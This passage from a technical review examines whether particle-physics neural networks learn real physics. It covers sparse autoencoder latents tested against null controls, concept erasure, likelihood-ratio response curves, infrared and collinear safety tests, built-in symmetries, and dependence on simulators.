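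Two results qualify this. In one of the four autoencoders, removing the large family of clean-event latents changed the predicted direction by about 10°, because the family included a latent that the autoencoder needs for accurate reconstruction. In the main autoencoder, one latent that is active in most events and rises with total charge failed validation but strongly affects the direction. Setting it to zero increased the error by 15° for bright, clean events. Raising it above its natural value also increased the error, so the output doesn't seem to use it as a measure of brightness. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues think it helps keep the 256 numbers in a form that the output can handle.

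The lack of a latent that tracks a quantity is also weak evidence that the network lacks information about it. No latent in the final layer tracked depth in the detector, but an autoencoder trained on the second layer had a latent that did, with an AUC of 0.986. A linear probe on the final layer separated events with large direction errors from those with small ones with an AUC of 0.925. No single latent passed validation for this, as the autoencoder had spread the information over many latents.

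### Latents against null controls

Comparing a latent with other latents from the same network doesn't show that training produced it. Neeraj and Sarkar designed their analysis in *What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (November 2026) to address this problem. They examined a published Particle Transformer that sorts simulated jets into ten classes with an accuracy of 0.746, using the energies and momenta of the jets' particles. They set their criteria before looking at the corresponding results and disclosed every later change.

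The same kind of sparse autoencoder was also trained on two null controls. The untrained control uses the same jets and architecture but random weights, so any physics found there comes from the input and the architecture. The shuffled control takes the trained network's activations, 128 numbers per particle, and shuffles each number separately across particles. For example, if two of the numbers are 3 and 30 for one particle, 5 and 50 for a second, and 8 and 80 for a third, shuffling might pair 3 with 80, 5 with 30 and 8 with 50. Each number keeps its own distribution, but the relations between numbers disappear.

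The usual measures of an autoencoder's quality did not distinguish the trained network from the controls. The autoencoder failed to reproduce 0.6% to 6.5% of the variance for the trained network and 0.6% to 3.7% for the untrained one. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different starting weights, 1% to 9% of the trained network's latents reappeared, compared with up to 32% for shuffled activations. Earlier work on language models had found the same problem.

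Neeraj and Sarkar therefore applied three criteria to each latent. Removing it had to change the network's ten outputs more than removing comparable random directions or latents from the shuffled control. Its activity had to match known observables better than latents from both controls did. A latent with nearly the same direction also had to appear in another autoencoder, trained from different starting weights, at a setting where latents reappeared more often than in the controls. The table shows how many latents from the last particle layer still qualified as each criterion was added.

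| Criterion | Latents left |
|---|---|
| Active often enough to test | 12,211 |
| Passes the causal test | 917 |
| Also matches known physics | 259 |
| Also has a close partner in another autoencoder | 37 |
| Also comes from a setting that beats the controls | 16 |
| Passes everything after correction for multiple testing | 0 |

The correction is necessary because a 5% threshold could let through about 611 of 12,211 latents by chance. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and accepts the first $k$ of them, for the largest $k$ that satisfies

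$$p_{(k)}\le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

with $q=0.05$ here. This keeps the expected share of false discoveries below 5%. Neeraj and Sarkar compared each latent with up to 4,999 random alternatives, so the smallest possible p-value in the causal test was 1/5,000. At that value, the rule needs $k\ge 0.0002\times 12{,}211/0.05\approx 49$ latents, and only 21 had it. The test for matching physics came closer, with 93 latents at its smallest p-value when it needed 98.

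More random comparisons would have let at most one individual latent pass all three tests, even if every latent at the smallest p-value had a true p-value of zero. The main obstacle was replication, which eliminated 222 of the 259 latents that passed the other two tests. Training the autoencoders on five times as many jets hardly helped.

As a group, however, the trained network's latents differ sharply from the controls. Of the trained network's latents, 7.5% passed the causal test, compared with 0.4% for shuffled activations and 0.3% for the untrained network. The shares that matched physics were 14.8%, 4.1% and 0.05%, respectively. In the trained network, 917 latents passed the causal test, whereas only about 45 would have passed at the shuffled control's rate. Most of the 917 therefore probably reflect something the network learned, although the evidence doesn't establish this for any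 individual latent.

Neeraj and Sarkar suggest a geometric reason. Jet observables are continuous and strongly correlated, so a network may store them together in a space of several dimensions. Two autoencoders can then describe the same space with different directions, just as two maps of a city can use different grids. Their replication test requires the directions to be nearly parallel. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues counted a latent as recurring if another autoencoder had one that responded to events in a similar way. This test is easier to pass, which may partly explain why their latents seem more stable.

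### Erasing known observables

If individual latents are unreliable, one can remove a whole concept instead. Linear concept erasure changes the activations so that no linear probe can recover a chosen quantity. Neeraj and Sarkar used a version called LEACE:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW(x-\mu), \qquad W=\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $\mu$ is its mean and $\Sigma_{xx}$ is its covariance matrix. The formula works from right to left. After the mean is subtracted, $W$ rescales the activations so that they have equal variance in every direction. $P$ keeps only the part that lies along directions correlated with the chosen quantity $z$, which are spanned by the columns of $W\Sigma_{xz}$. $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from the original activations. This makes the covariance between $r(x)$ and $z$ zero while changing the activations as little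 as possible.

The earlier example with a suppressor pixel shows what this does. Pixel 1 held a signal plus noise, $x_1=s+d$, and pixel 2 held only the noise, $x_2=d$. Erasing $s$ with LEACE gives

$$r(x)=\big(x_1-(x_1-x_2),\;x_2\big)=(d,\,d).$$

The method identifies $x_1-x_2$ as the signal and subtracts it from pixel 1. It leaves pixel 2 unchanged because that pixel contains no signal.

Neeraj and Sarkar erased observables from the 128 numbers with which the network summarises each jet just before classifying it. The full set had 108 observables: 101 energy flow polynomials, two versions of the jet mass, the width, the number of particles, a measure of how unevenly the particles share the momentum, and the ratios $\tau_{21}$ and $\tau_{32}$ (low for jets with two and three cores, respectively). Erasing all of them removed only 17 of the 128 dimensions but cut the accuracy from 0.746 to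 0.413. Erasing random subspaces of the same size reduced it to 0.699 on average.

| What they erased | Dimensions removed | Loss of accuracy | Loss for random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| All known observables | 17 | 0.333 | 0.047 |
| Energy flow polynomials | 11 | 0.252 | 0.028 |
| $\tau_{21}$ | 19 | 0.170 | 0.054 |
| Number of particles | 19 | 0.144 | 0.053 |
| $\tau_{32}$ | 19 | 0.123 | 0.054 |
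| Jet mass (incomplete) | 19 | 0.268 | 0.053 |
| True class (should destroy accuracy) | 9 | 0.652 | 0.022 |
| Angle around the beam (should not matter) | 19 | 0.063 | 0.053 |

The last two rows are checks, and both gave the expected results. Erasing the true class reduced accuracy to 0.094, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Erasing the angle around the beam reduced accuracy no more than random erasure did, within the uncertainties.

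For jet mass, the researchers divided the values into 20 bins and tried to erase the bin, which would also remove information such as whether the mass is close to the W's. A probe still identified the correct bin 9.9% of the time, above their limit of 7.2%, so they made no claim about mass from this test, even though the loss was large. The same happened with the jet's width, the measure of momentum sharing and the second version of the mass.

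These results are strong evidence that the network uses information linked to the known observables, but they don't fully show that it uses the observables themselves. Mass, width and the other observables differ between the ten classes, so erasing them also removes some of the information about the class, even if the network derived that information from something else. Erasing random subspaces doesn't control for this because those subspaces may not align with the differences between classes. A stricter control would erase an invented quantity that has the same correlation with the classes but no other physical meaning.

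A similar test for the photon gap could avoid much of this problem by fitting the eraser on photons alone. All photons have the same true label, so the eraser would find directions that vary with gap length rather than directions that separate photons from electrons. If removing those directions made photons with long gaps score more like photons with short ones, and removing random directions had little effect, the network would probably be using the gap.

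### How much do the known observables explain?

LEACE removes only the information that a linear probe can read, so the network may still recover non-linear traces of the erased observables. The accuracy of 0.413 after erasure is therefore an upper limit on how well the network can perform without those observables, and does not by itself show that the network has learned a large amount of unknown physics.

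Neeraj and Sarkar also trained new classifiers on the 108 observables alone. A small neural network reached an accuracy of 0.600, boosted decision trees 0.578 and a linear classifier 0.537. The best of these is 0.146 below the Particle Transformer. This gap is an upper estimate, because the small network still improved when they increased its training sample from 100,000 to 200,000 jets.

The shortfall was largest for Higgs bosons that decay to bottom quarks, where the small network found 30 percentage points fewer of the true cases. The next largest shortfalls were for Higgs decays to charm quarks and top decays that produce an electron or muon. Identifying these jets depends partly on the types of particle they contain. None of the 108 observables measures particle type, but the Particle Transformer can partly infer it from particle masses implicit in its inputs. So at least some of the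 unexplained accuracy probably comes from familiar physics that was missing from the list of observables.

### Removing groups of latents

Because they had not fully erased the jet mass, Neeraj and Sarkar ran a second test. They grouped the latents in the last particle layer by the observable each one matched best, removed one group at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell. For comparison, they removed 999 random groups with the same number of latents and about the same total strength. Matching the strength matters because a larger change to the activations lowers accuracy more, whatever the latents represent.

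Removing the jet-mass group lowered accuracy by 0.047 to 0.081 across three autoencoders that differed in size or sparsity, while removing random groups lowered it by 0.008 to 0.014. The researchers retrained each autoencoder twice from new starting weights, and the mass group passed every time. At most 15% of the latents in a group had a close match in the corresponding group from another training run, but the groups mostly covered overlapping parts of activation space. This supports the idea that the network stores mass in a shared space that each autoencoder divides up differently.

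The evidence for other observables was weaker. Groups matching $\tau_2$, which measures how much energy lies away from two axes in the jet, passed repeatedly in two of the three autoencoders, with losses of 0.01 or less. Groups matching the number of particles did less damage than random groups, even though erasing that number from the final summary had clearly reduced accuracy. Perhaps the network counts particles only when it combines them into the summary, but Neeraj and Sarkar have not tested this.

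A successful removal shows that the network uses information associated with mass, but not that it computes the mass. The network's internal estimate of the mass also shifts when someone splits a particle in two, although the true mass stays the same.

### Results that the controls overturned

Several findings in this study would have looked convincing without the controls. The original causal test compared each latent with random directions spread evenly over all 128 dimensions. By design, only 5% of ordinary latents should have passed, but between 9% and 63% did. This is probably because the activations vary mostly along a few directions and the output depends on few of them, so a random direction usually misses the ones that matter and almost any latent looks influential by comparison. Under this test, 58 latents passed all the criteria, and many of them appeared to track jet mass or muons.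 Neeraj and Sarkar then changed the test to compare each latent with random directions that match the spread of the activations and with latents from the shuffled control. They checked the new test on the controls before applying it to the trained network.

Neeraj and Sarkar discarded every erasure result from the last particle layer because they could not explain one of them. Erasure had also seemed to work there at first, since removing all known observables lowered accuracy by 0.145, compared with 0.044 for random subspaces. But removing the jet's angle around the beam lowered accuracy by 0.070, more than any of 999 random erasures, even though the network's inputs don't depend on this angle.

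In one autoencoder, removing the latents that matched $\tau_1$, a measure of how widely a jet's energy spreads around a single axis, lowered accuracy by 0.036. This was about twelve times the loss for random groups, but the comparison was unfair because the $\tau_1$ group was twice as strong as the random ones. Removing the latents that matched the measure of momentum sharing, which passed the strength check, lowered accuracy by up to 0.060, one of the largest effects in the study. When the researchers retrained the autoencoders from new starting weights, the corresponding groups failed the tests.

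## Testing for exact laws and symmetries

A network can store and use a physical quantity but still respond to changes in the input in ways that physics rules out. Under Newton's law of gravity, for example, doubling the distance between two masses cuts the force to a quarter. A network whose predicted force fell to a third would be using the right quantity, distance, but breaking the law. If a symmetry holds, certain changes to the input should not affect the output. Other laws specify how much the output should change, so a researcher can compare the network's whole response curve with a calculated one.

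### The response curve of an ideal classifier

For a classifier, the calculated curve comes from probability theory. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of an image $x$ among photons and $q(x)$ its density among electrons, with equal numbers of each. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy, a loss that charges $-\ln f(x)$ for each photon and $-\ln(1-f(x))$ for each electron, where $f$ is the photon score. The average charge at $x$ is proportional to $-p\ln f-q\ln(1-f)$, which is smallest when

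$$\frac{p(x)}{f(x)}=\frac{q(x)}{1-f(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{f(x)}{1-f(x)}=\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The log-odds of an ideal classifier therefore equal the log-likelihood ratio. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) includes a version of this proof, and *Learning Likelihood Ratios with Neural Network Classifiers* (2023) shows that a squared-error loss leads to the same ratio.

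Take an idealised detector in which the trunk's dE/dx, $x$, follows a bell curve centred on 2 MeV/cm for electrons and 4 MeV/cm for photons, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the trunk is the only evidence, the log-odds for a photon should be

$$\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=\frac{(x-2)^2-(x-4)^2}{2\times0.5^2}=8(x-3).$$

At 3 MeV/cm the two particles are equally likely, and at 3.5 MeV/cm the odds are $e^4$, or about 55 to 1, in favour of a photon. Accuracy and AUC can't test most of this curve, because any score that rises with $x$ and crosses 0.5 at 3 MeV/cm has an accuracy of 97.7% and an AUC of 0.998. A network with log-odds of $2(x-3)$ has the same accuracy and AUC, even though it gives odds of only 2.7 to 1 at 3.5 MeV/cm.

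A researcher could measure a real network's curve by rescaling the charge in the first few centimetres of a simulated shower to a series of values and recording the raw photon output minus the raw electron output at each one. If trunk charge varies independently of the other evidence within each particle type, the curve for every shower should have a slope of 8 per MeV/cm. Other evidence and an unequal training sample only move the curve up or down. For example, training on nine electrons for every photon lowers the whole curve by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

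A trained network's output may be only an increasing function of the likelihood ratio, rather than the ratio itself. *A Guide to Constraining Effective Field Theories with Machine Learning* (2018) describes how to calibrate raw outputs into better estimates of the ratio. For this test, the calibration has to use ordinary, unedited events with all their evidence. Calibrating on trunk dE/dx alone would make the test worthless, because it would turn any increasing curve into $8(x-3)$.

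Energy loss in real trunks doesn't follow a bell curve. In *First results on ProtoDUNE-SP liquid argon time projection chamber performance* (2020), which describes a large prototype detector at CERN, the electron distribution has the lopsided shape that rare large energy losses produce. *Reconstruction and Measurement of O(100) MeV Energy Electromagnetic Activity* (2019) reports that MicroBooNE's photons peak at 4 MeV/cm, with a second peak at 2 MeV/cm caused by Compton scattering, electron–positron pairs that share their energy very unevenly, and reconstruction errors. Of the selected photons, 21% fell below 3 MeV/cm, compared with 2.3% under the idealised curve.

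If a fifth of photons have trunks exactly like an electron's, the likelihood ratio becomes $0.2+0.8\,e^{8(x-3)}$, which never falls below 0.2. A good network should then never favour an electron by more than 5 to 1 based on trunk charge alone, however low that charge is. The straight line gives 3,000 to 1 at 2 MeV/cm, so a network that followed it would be using the right feature but would be far too confident.

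The photon gap has an even less intuitive curve. Suppose that dead wires give 2% of electrons a false gap, equally likely to have any length up to 30 cm. For a gap of length $d$ in this range, the log-odds for a photon are

$$\ln\frac{e^{-d/18}/18}{0.02/30}\approx 4.4-\frac{d}{18}.$$

A gap of 2 cm favours a photon by about 74 to 1, but a gap of 20 cm favours it by only 27 to 1, because few photons travel that far before converting. A network that had learned only "the longer the gap, the more likely a photon" would have a curve that rises between these two gaps when it should fall.

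When the evidence has too many dimensions to plot, a second classifier can replace the curve. *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) multiplies the weight of each event in one sample by the estimated likelihood ratio. If the ratio is right, the weighted sample matches the other sample, and a second classifier trained to distinguish them does no better than chance.

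### Likelihood ratios for jets

For quark and gluon jets, theorists can calculate the likelihood ratio from the theory of the strong force. *QCD Masterclass Lectures on Jet Physics and Machine Learning* (2024) explains that, in the simplest approximation, gluons emit 9/4 times as much radiation as quarks but in the same pattern, so only the number of emissions, $n$, helps tell them apart. Each extra emission multiplies the odds of a gluon by 9/4, which adds 0.81 to the log-odds. This gives a theoretical reason to expect a good network to respond to the number of particles, as the one studied by Vent and colleagues did.

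Dreyer, Soyez and Takacs (2021), in *Quarks and gluons in the Lund plane*, extended the calculation, for example by including splittings in which a quark passes most of its energy to a gluon. They then simulated simplified jets for which their formula is exact and trained networks of different sizes on them. Networks with layers of at least 32 nodes came within 1% of the formula's AUC. This is better evidence than equal AUCs usually provide, because only a score that ranks jets in the same order as the likelihood ratio can match its performance at every threshold. The comparison still doesn't test the slope, since rescaling the score doesn't change the ranking.

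On fully simulated jets, the networks did better than the formula. When both kept the same share of quark jets, between 20% and 50%, the networks kept a third to a half as many gluon jets as the formula did. Dreyer and colleagues attribute much of the difference to effects their calculation leaves out, such as radiation at wide angles. A mismatch between network and theory can therefore come from the theory's approximations.

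The same ambiguity has made it harder to find the best possible performance on realistic jets. *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2024) used a generator, a network that produces synthetic jets with known probabilities. These probabilities give the likelihood ratio of each jet, and classifying by that ratio is optimal. Classifiers trained on synthetic top-quark jets fell well short of this optimum. Koller and Reyes-González (2026), in *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, found much smaller gaps for W, Z and some Higgs jets.

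However, Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, trained the same type of generator on jets from a second generator whose true likelihood ratio they could calculate. The trained generator's ratio separated top jets from ordinary ones far better than the true ratio did. They conclude that this type of generator overstates the best possible performance and that current classifiers may already be close to the real limit. Researchers therefore need to check a likelihood ratio's accuracy before comparing a network with it.

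### Infrared and collinear safety

Some laws require no likelihood ratio, because they concern changes that should have no effect. The sharpest example in jet physics is infrared and collinear safety. If an observable $O$ depends on each particle's energy $E_i$ and direction $\hat n_i$, it is infrared safe when

$$\lim_{E\to0}O\big(\ldots,(E,\hat n)\big)=O(\ldots),$$

and collinear safe when

$$O\big(\ldots,(\lambda E,\hat n),((1-\lambda)E,\hat n)\big)=O\big(\ldots,(E,\hat n)\big),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1.$$

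Jet mass passes both tests because adding a particle of vanishing energy or splitting a particle into parallel ones doesn't change the jet's total energy or momentum. The number of particles fails both. The sum of squared momentum shares, which Collado and colleagues found useful for electrons, passes the first test but fails the second, because when a particle with half of the momentum splits evenly, its contribution drops from 0.25 to 0.125.

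A classifier as a whole doesn't have to be infrared and collinear safe, since the number of particles helps tell quarks from gluons. In liquid argon, collinear safety would be a mistake because it would hide the doubled ionization charge at the start of a photon shower. The test makes more sense for a particular quantity inside a network. If some combination of activations represents jet mass, it should respond to changes in the input as jet mass does.

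### Splitting one particle in the Particle Transformer

Neeraj and Sarkar ran this test, with 49,999 jets, on the Particle Transformer from which they had erased known observables. In one version, they split each jet's most energetic particle into two exactly parallel halves. In another, they added a massless particle with a hundred-thousandth of the jet's energy. They measured the average shift in each observable and in a linear probe's estimate of it from the network's activations. They expressed both shifts as fractions of the normal spread between jets.

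| Quantity | Exact split: observable | Exact split: readout | Soft particle: observable | Soft particle: readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet mass | 0.00014 | 0.066 | 0.00017 | 0.255 |
| Energy flow polynomials (average) | 0.000005 | 0.096 | 0.0005 | 0.192 |
| $\tau_{21}$ | 0.00001 | 0.116 | 0.0002 | 0.194 |
| Number of particles | 0.066 | 0.093 | 0.066 | 0.122 |

An exact split changed the network's readout of jet mass nearly 500 times as much as it changed the mass itself. (The mass probably changed only because each half kept the original particle's full rest mass.) The mass readout changed about as much as the readout of particle number, which a split should change. The split also changed the predicted class for 7.3% of jets, and the soft particle changed it for 11.3%. Neeraj and Sarkar conclude that the network uses safe information but doesn't store it in a safe way.

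The conclusion is sound for these readouts, but they were already approximate, with an $R^2$ between 0.55 and 0.93. Even at 0.93, the typical error is about 0.26 of the spread, four times the shift in the mass readout under an exact split. The probe might also be partly responsible for the shift. Heavier jets tend to have more particles, so a probe fitted on ordinary jets can improve its mass estimate by using activations that track particle number. Fitting a new probe on split and unsplit jets together would show whether the activations also encode mass in a way that does not change under splitting.

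The soft-particle result has a more serious limitation. A hundred-thousandth of the jet's energy is only about 10 MeV, at the edge of the range of momenta that the network accepts, and Neeraj and Sarkar caution that the test mainly shows how the network extrapolates. When the added particle had 10 to 100 times more energy, it moved the readouts by 0.02 to 0.05, which is much less but still at least three times Neeraj and Sarkar's threshold for calling a quantity unsafe. The exact split may also be an unusual input, because the network receives the logarithm of the angle between each pair of particles, which has no finite value when the angle is zero. Splits with a small opening angle avoid this problem, and one with an angle of 0.001 moved the network's outputs by 0.163 of their spread, compared with 0.123 for the exact split.

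They repeated the test on a version of the network also trained with particle identities, charges and track measurements. An exact split changed its predicted class for 2.6% of jets and moved its readouts by 0.083 to 0.161. A soft photon changed the class for only 0.4% of jets and moved the readouts by 0.016 to 0.031. Both versions therefore fail under splitting, but the second responds much less than the first to very soft particles.

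A similar test on individual latents was uninformative. If a latent represented one particle's contribution to a safe sum, its values for the two halves would add up to its value for the original particle. No latent came close, but neither did any latent from the untrained or shuffled controls.

### Finding and repairing an infrared flaw

A network's response to soft particles can also reveal a shortcut unrelated to jet physics. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, studied OmniLearned, a network trained on more than a billion jets from seven datasets. They set its smallest version to accept 80% of W jets. Adding one photon with 0.1% of the jet's transverse momentum cut this to 54%. In a simulated measurement where a quarter of the jets were W jets, the same change lowered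 the estimated share of W jets to 12%.

OmniLearned responded to very soft photons because it had learned that they identify a dataset. As the photon's momentum was lowered from 10 GeV, the response fell slowly, as expected, but below 0.85 GeV it jumped. That is the momentum of the softest photons in JetClass, the dataset that supplied the W jets. OmniLearned also trained on JetClass-II, which has lower thresholds, and 71% of the jets in that dataset contain at least one neutral particle too soft to appear in JetClass. Adding a 0.3 GeV photon to a JetClass jet lowered the probability that OmniLearned assigned to the correct dataset from 99% to 1.5%. An earlier version trained only on JetClass did not show this sensitivity. The Particle Transformer also trained only on JetClass, so this can't explain its response to soft particles.

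Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues compared three repairs. They either retrained part of the network with a penalty for responding to soft particles, removed three latents that detected those particles, or had agents based on the language model Claude Opus 5.5 edit the weights directly. The agents could not run the network themselves and had at most 50 queries each. In the table, a value of 1 is the original network's response.

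| Repair | W jets accepted after adding a soft photon | Remaining response to soft particles | Response to meaningful changes | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Retraining | 79% | 0.06 | 0.90 | 63,240 |
| Removing three latents | 78% | 0.11 | 0.78 | 1,533 |
| Language-model agents | 79% | 0.05 | 1.01 | 10,122 |

A network could ignore soft particles by ignoring everything, so the fourth column measures its response to changes that should affect the output, such as a wider spread of particles. Removing the latents impaired this response the most, and the agents impaired it almost not at all. The agents' errors differed by up to a factor of three between runs. The agents in the table could also look up the correct outputs for any jet. Agents that had only a description of the flaw left nearly three times as much error.

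The repairs also helped with tasks that the researchers had not used to design them. A soft photon had reduced the share of jets accepted by nine classifiers, one for each type of signal jet, from 80% to between 12% and 61%. After the agents' repair, the share stayed between 78% and 80%. The researchers then trained a new output to predict jet mass. With the original network, a soft photon shifted this prediction by 10.6 GeV, although the true mass changed by only 0.2 GeV. The agents' edits and removing latents each reduced the shift to 1.1 GeV, but retraining left it at 5.0 GeV. Retraining seems to have corrected the classifier's response more thoroughly than the information the classifier uses.

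None of the repaired networks is strictly infrared safe, because the remaining response stayed small but didn't fall towards zero down to 1 MeV. Deleting the soft neutral particles before the jet enters the network is a much simpler remedy, and it restored the acceptance to 79% without changing any weights. This cut makes the output exactly independent of neutral particles below the threshold, but the network has learned nothing new about soft radiation.

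### Networks with built-in symmetries

Architecture can guarantee conformity as well. Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2018), in *Energy Flow Networks*, designed a network whose output has the form

$$F\Big(\sum_i z_i\,\Phi(\hat n_i)\Big),$$

where $z_i$ is a particle's share of the momentum, and $\Phi$ and $F$ are functions that the network learns. A particle with $z=0$ adds nothing to the sum. If a particle splits into parallel parts, the parts contribute $\lambda z\Phi+(1-\lambda)z\Phi=z\Phi$, the same as before. The output is therefore safe for any continuous $F$ and $\Phi$, including those of an untrained network with random weights. Finding that a trained one is safe confirms the design and reveals nothing about what it learned. Gambhir and colleagues call properties of this kind intrinsic, as opposed to post hoc ones, which researchers establish by analysing a finished model.

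The guarantee slightly reduces performance. For quark and gluon jets, the safe network had an AUC of 0.882, compared with 0.891 for a version without the restriction.

Komiske and colleagues also found a pattern that the design does not impose. The learned functions in $\Phi$ divide the jet into regions, like the pixels of an image, that are small near the centre and larger towards the edge. Radiation in a jet looks roughly the same at every angular scale, so it spreads evenly in the logarithm of the angle $\theta$ from the jet's axis. Pixels matched to this pattern should have areas proportional to $\theta^2$. The fitted exponent was about 1.6, so a pixel ten times farther out was about 40 times larger instead of 100. The researchers say the network has "in a sense" understood this property of the strong force. The pattern is better evidence of learning than the network's safety, although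 the match is only approximate.

Special relativity provides another symmetry. A Lorentz transformation rotates a jet or describes it from the viewpoint of a moving observer, and neither should change what kind of particle produced the jet. *An Efficient Lorentz Equivariant Graph Neural Network for Jet Tagging* (2022) introduced a classifier whose output stays the same under these transformations by design. *Lorentz-Equivariance without Limitations* (2025) reports that all the top-performing classifiers in a comparison on JetClass had this symmetry.

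In *What Do Lorentz-Equivariant Jet Taggers Learn?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) tested five classifiers of top-quark jets. Random Lorentz transformations changed the raw outputs of two symmetric networks, L-GATr and L-GATr-slim, by less than 1%. The outputs of a third, LLoCa-T, changed by about 13%; its method of enforcing the symmetry is more sensitive to rounding errors. The outputs of two ordinary networks changed by about 120% and 334%. These percentages exaggerate the practical effect because they become huge when the original output is near zero. For L-GATr and L-GATr-slim, the researchers transformed a built-in reference to the beam direction along with the jet, so the test doesn't show that the output would stay the same if only the jet were transformed.

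Agarwal and colleagues treat this result as a check on the networks, not a discovery. They then used linear probes to predict each particle's pseudorapidity, which measures its angle to the beam and changes under Lorentz transformations. The $R^2$ was about 0 for the symmetric networks and 0.15 and 0.29 for the ordinary ones, a difference that also follows largely from the networks' design. Jet mass, which the symmetry leaves unchanged, could be read from all five networks with an $R^2$ of at least 0.95, so a network doesn't need the symmetry to encode mass.

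Switching off parts of L-GATr was more informative. The network's activations include ordinary numbers, vectors and bivectors (quantities that represent oriented planes in spacetime). Setting all the bivectors to zero lowered the AUC by only 0.001, and a network trained without them did just as well. These tests showed that identifying top quarks doesn't require bivectors even though the symmetry permits them, which no one could have learned from the network's design.

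Removing the vectors lowered the AUC by 0.809, 0.239 and 0.219 in three networks trained from different starting weights. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that each network divides the information differently between vectors and ordinary numbers. But the 0.809 drop is misleading. It left an AUC of about 0.18, which means the network then ranked most pairs of jets in the wrong order. Reversing its scores would give 0.82, slightly above the other two networks' AUCs after removal, so the three networks may be more alike than they appear from the drops in AUC.

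### Is approximate conformity enough?

A network that isn't built to obey a law will rarely obey it exactly, and training does little to enforce exactness. In the comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, the AUC was 0.9869 for L-GATr and 0.9856 for the less accurate of the two ordinary networks, so violating a basic symmetry of nature reduced accuracy very little on this task. Requiring networks to obey laws exactly would rule out almost every claim of learning, and it would be an odd requirement because Newton's law is itself an approximation.

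A network's deviation from an exact law can usefully be compared with the precision that a task needs and with the deviation of a network that hasn't learned the law. The Particle Transformer's readout of jet mass does tolerably well on the first comparison, because splitting a particle shifts the readout by less than its normal error. It does badly on the second, because the readout of particle number shifts by a similar amount. The network can fairly be described as storing a rough estimate of mass, but not one that is "approximately collinear safe".

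When a law concerns a limit, the trend toward that limit also matters. As the added particle became softer, the original Particle Transformer's response grew, while the response of the version with particle identities slowly fell, which is at least the right direction for infrared safety. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues point out that no finite set of tests can establish infrared safety, although a single clear failure can refute it.

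Matching a likelihood ratio supports a narrower claim than obeying a symmetry, because the ratio can change from one sample to another. In the idealised trunk example, the slope of 8 is the distance between the two averages divided by the squared width, $2/0.5^2$. If extra noise doubled the width to 1 MeV/cm, the ideal slope would fall to 2. A network trained before the change would keep its slope of 8 and become badly overconfident, even though it had learned its training sample perfectly. An exact split, however, leaves jet mass unchanged in every sample.

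A claim that a network approximately follows a law should therefore state how large the deviation is and what range the researchers tested. For the photon gap, they might report that the share of photons mistaken for electrons stays within 5% of $1-e^{-4/\lambda}$ for mean conversion distances $\lambda$ between 9 and 18 cm. Another group could check this, and it would remain useful even if the law failed outside that range.

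## Whether the result holds outside the simulation

A network that closely follows the law of photon conversion may have learned only what its simulator contains. The training labels come from simulation, as do nearly all the events researchers use to test for learned physics. Suppose GEANT4 used a mean conversion distance of 15 cm in liquid argon instead of 18 cm. A network trained on its photons would learn 15 cm, and a test on more GEANT4 photons would confirm the wrong value. Masking, probing and erasure can't reveal such an error, because the simulated data used to check the network contain it too.

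In terms of the likelihood ratio, let $p$ and $q$ be the true probability densities of an image for photons and electrons, and $p_{\rm sim}$ and $q_{\rm sim}$ the simulated ones. An ideal classifier trained on simulation has the log-odds

$$\ln\frac{p_{\rm sim}}{q_{\rm sim}}=\ln\frac{p}{q}+\ln\frac{p_{\rm sim}}{p}-\ln\frac{q_{\rm sim}}{q}.$$

The last two terms are the simulator's errors for photons and for electrons. The errors cancel if the simulator makes a certain kind of image 20% too common for both particles, but if it does so only for photons, the network's log-odds for those images are too high by $\ln 1.2$, or 0.18. Using this false difference between the particles lowers the training loss, just as using a real one does.

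### Tested theory and adjustable models

The strongest reply is that the simulator encodes tested theory. GEANT4 contains the Bethe equation and the cross section for pair production, which physicists have checked for decades, so a network that learns them from simulated images has indirectly learned about nature. Real data support this for electromagnetic showers. For example, ArgoNeuT's measurement of electron dE/dx was within 1% of the prediction. For the photon gap and the trunk, errors in simulating the detector's noise, dead wires and charge calibration are probably a larger risk than errors in the simulated physics.

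The reply is weaker where theorists can't calculate the process. Larkoski and colleagues list three ingredients of a prediction for jet mass. Two come from expanding the theory of the strong force in powers of its coupling. The third covers hadronisation, the formation of ordinary particles from quarks and gluons, where that expansion fails. Simulation programs use adjustable models for this step. Pythia treats the force between quarks as a string that stretches and breaks into particles, while Herwig gathers quarks into clusters that decay.

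Simulations of collisions between neutrinos and nuclei also depend on such models. Alonso-Monsalve and colleagues trained their FASERCAL network on events from GENIE and tested it on events from another program, NuWro. Each pair of events had the same incoming neutrino, vertex and target nucleus. The AUC for the type of interaction barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.928, but the AUC for identifying charm quarks fell from 0.864 to 0.721. The charm AUC also fell by 0.143 for two other versions of the network, one of them without any pre-training, so the drop did not depend on the pre-training method.

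A network's AUC may be lower on a second simulator because the network relied on a peculiarity of the first, or because the second simulator's events are harder to classify. Training and testing another network on NuWro would distinguish between these explanations. If its AUC on charm were about 0.86, the first network would have missed usable information or relied on features that don't carry over to NuWro. If its AUC were only 0.72, the NuWro events would be harder to classify.

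Agreement with a measured constant can also be a less independent test than it looks. Rolph and colleagues used a network to pick out pions that shower in their crystal calorimeter, then fitted the distance the pions travelled before showering. The fit gave an interaction length of 26.8 ± 1.9 cm, compared with a tabulated 26.72 cm. But the pions were simulated with GEANT4, which draws on the same kind of cross-section data as the table. The match is good evidence that the network selected the right pions in the simulation, but little evidence that it would do so in a real beam.

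### Particle masses in the Particle Transformer's inputs

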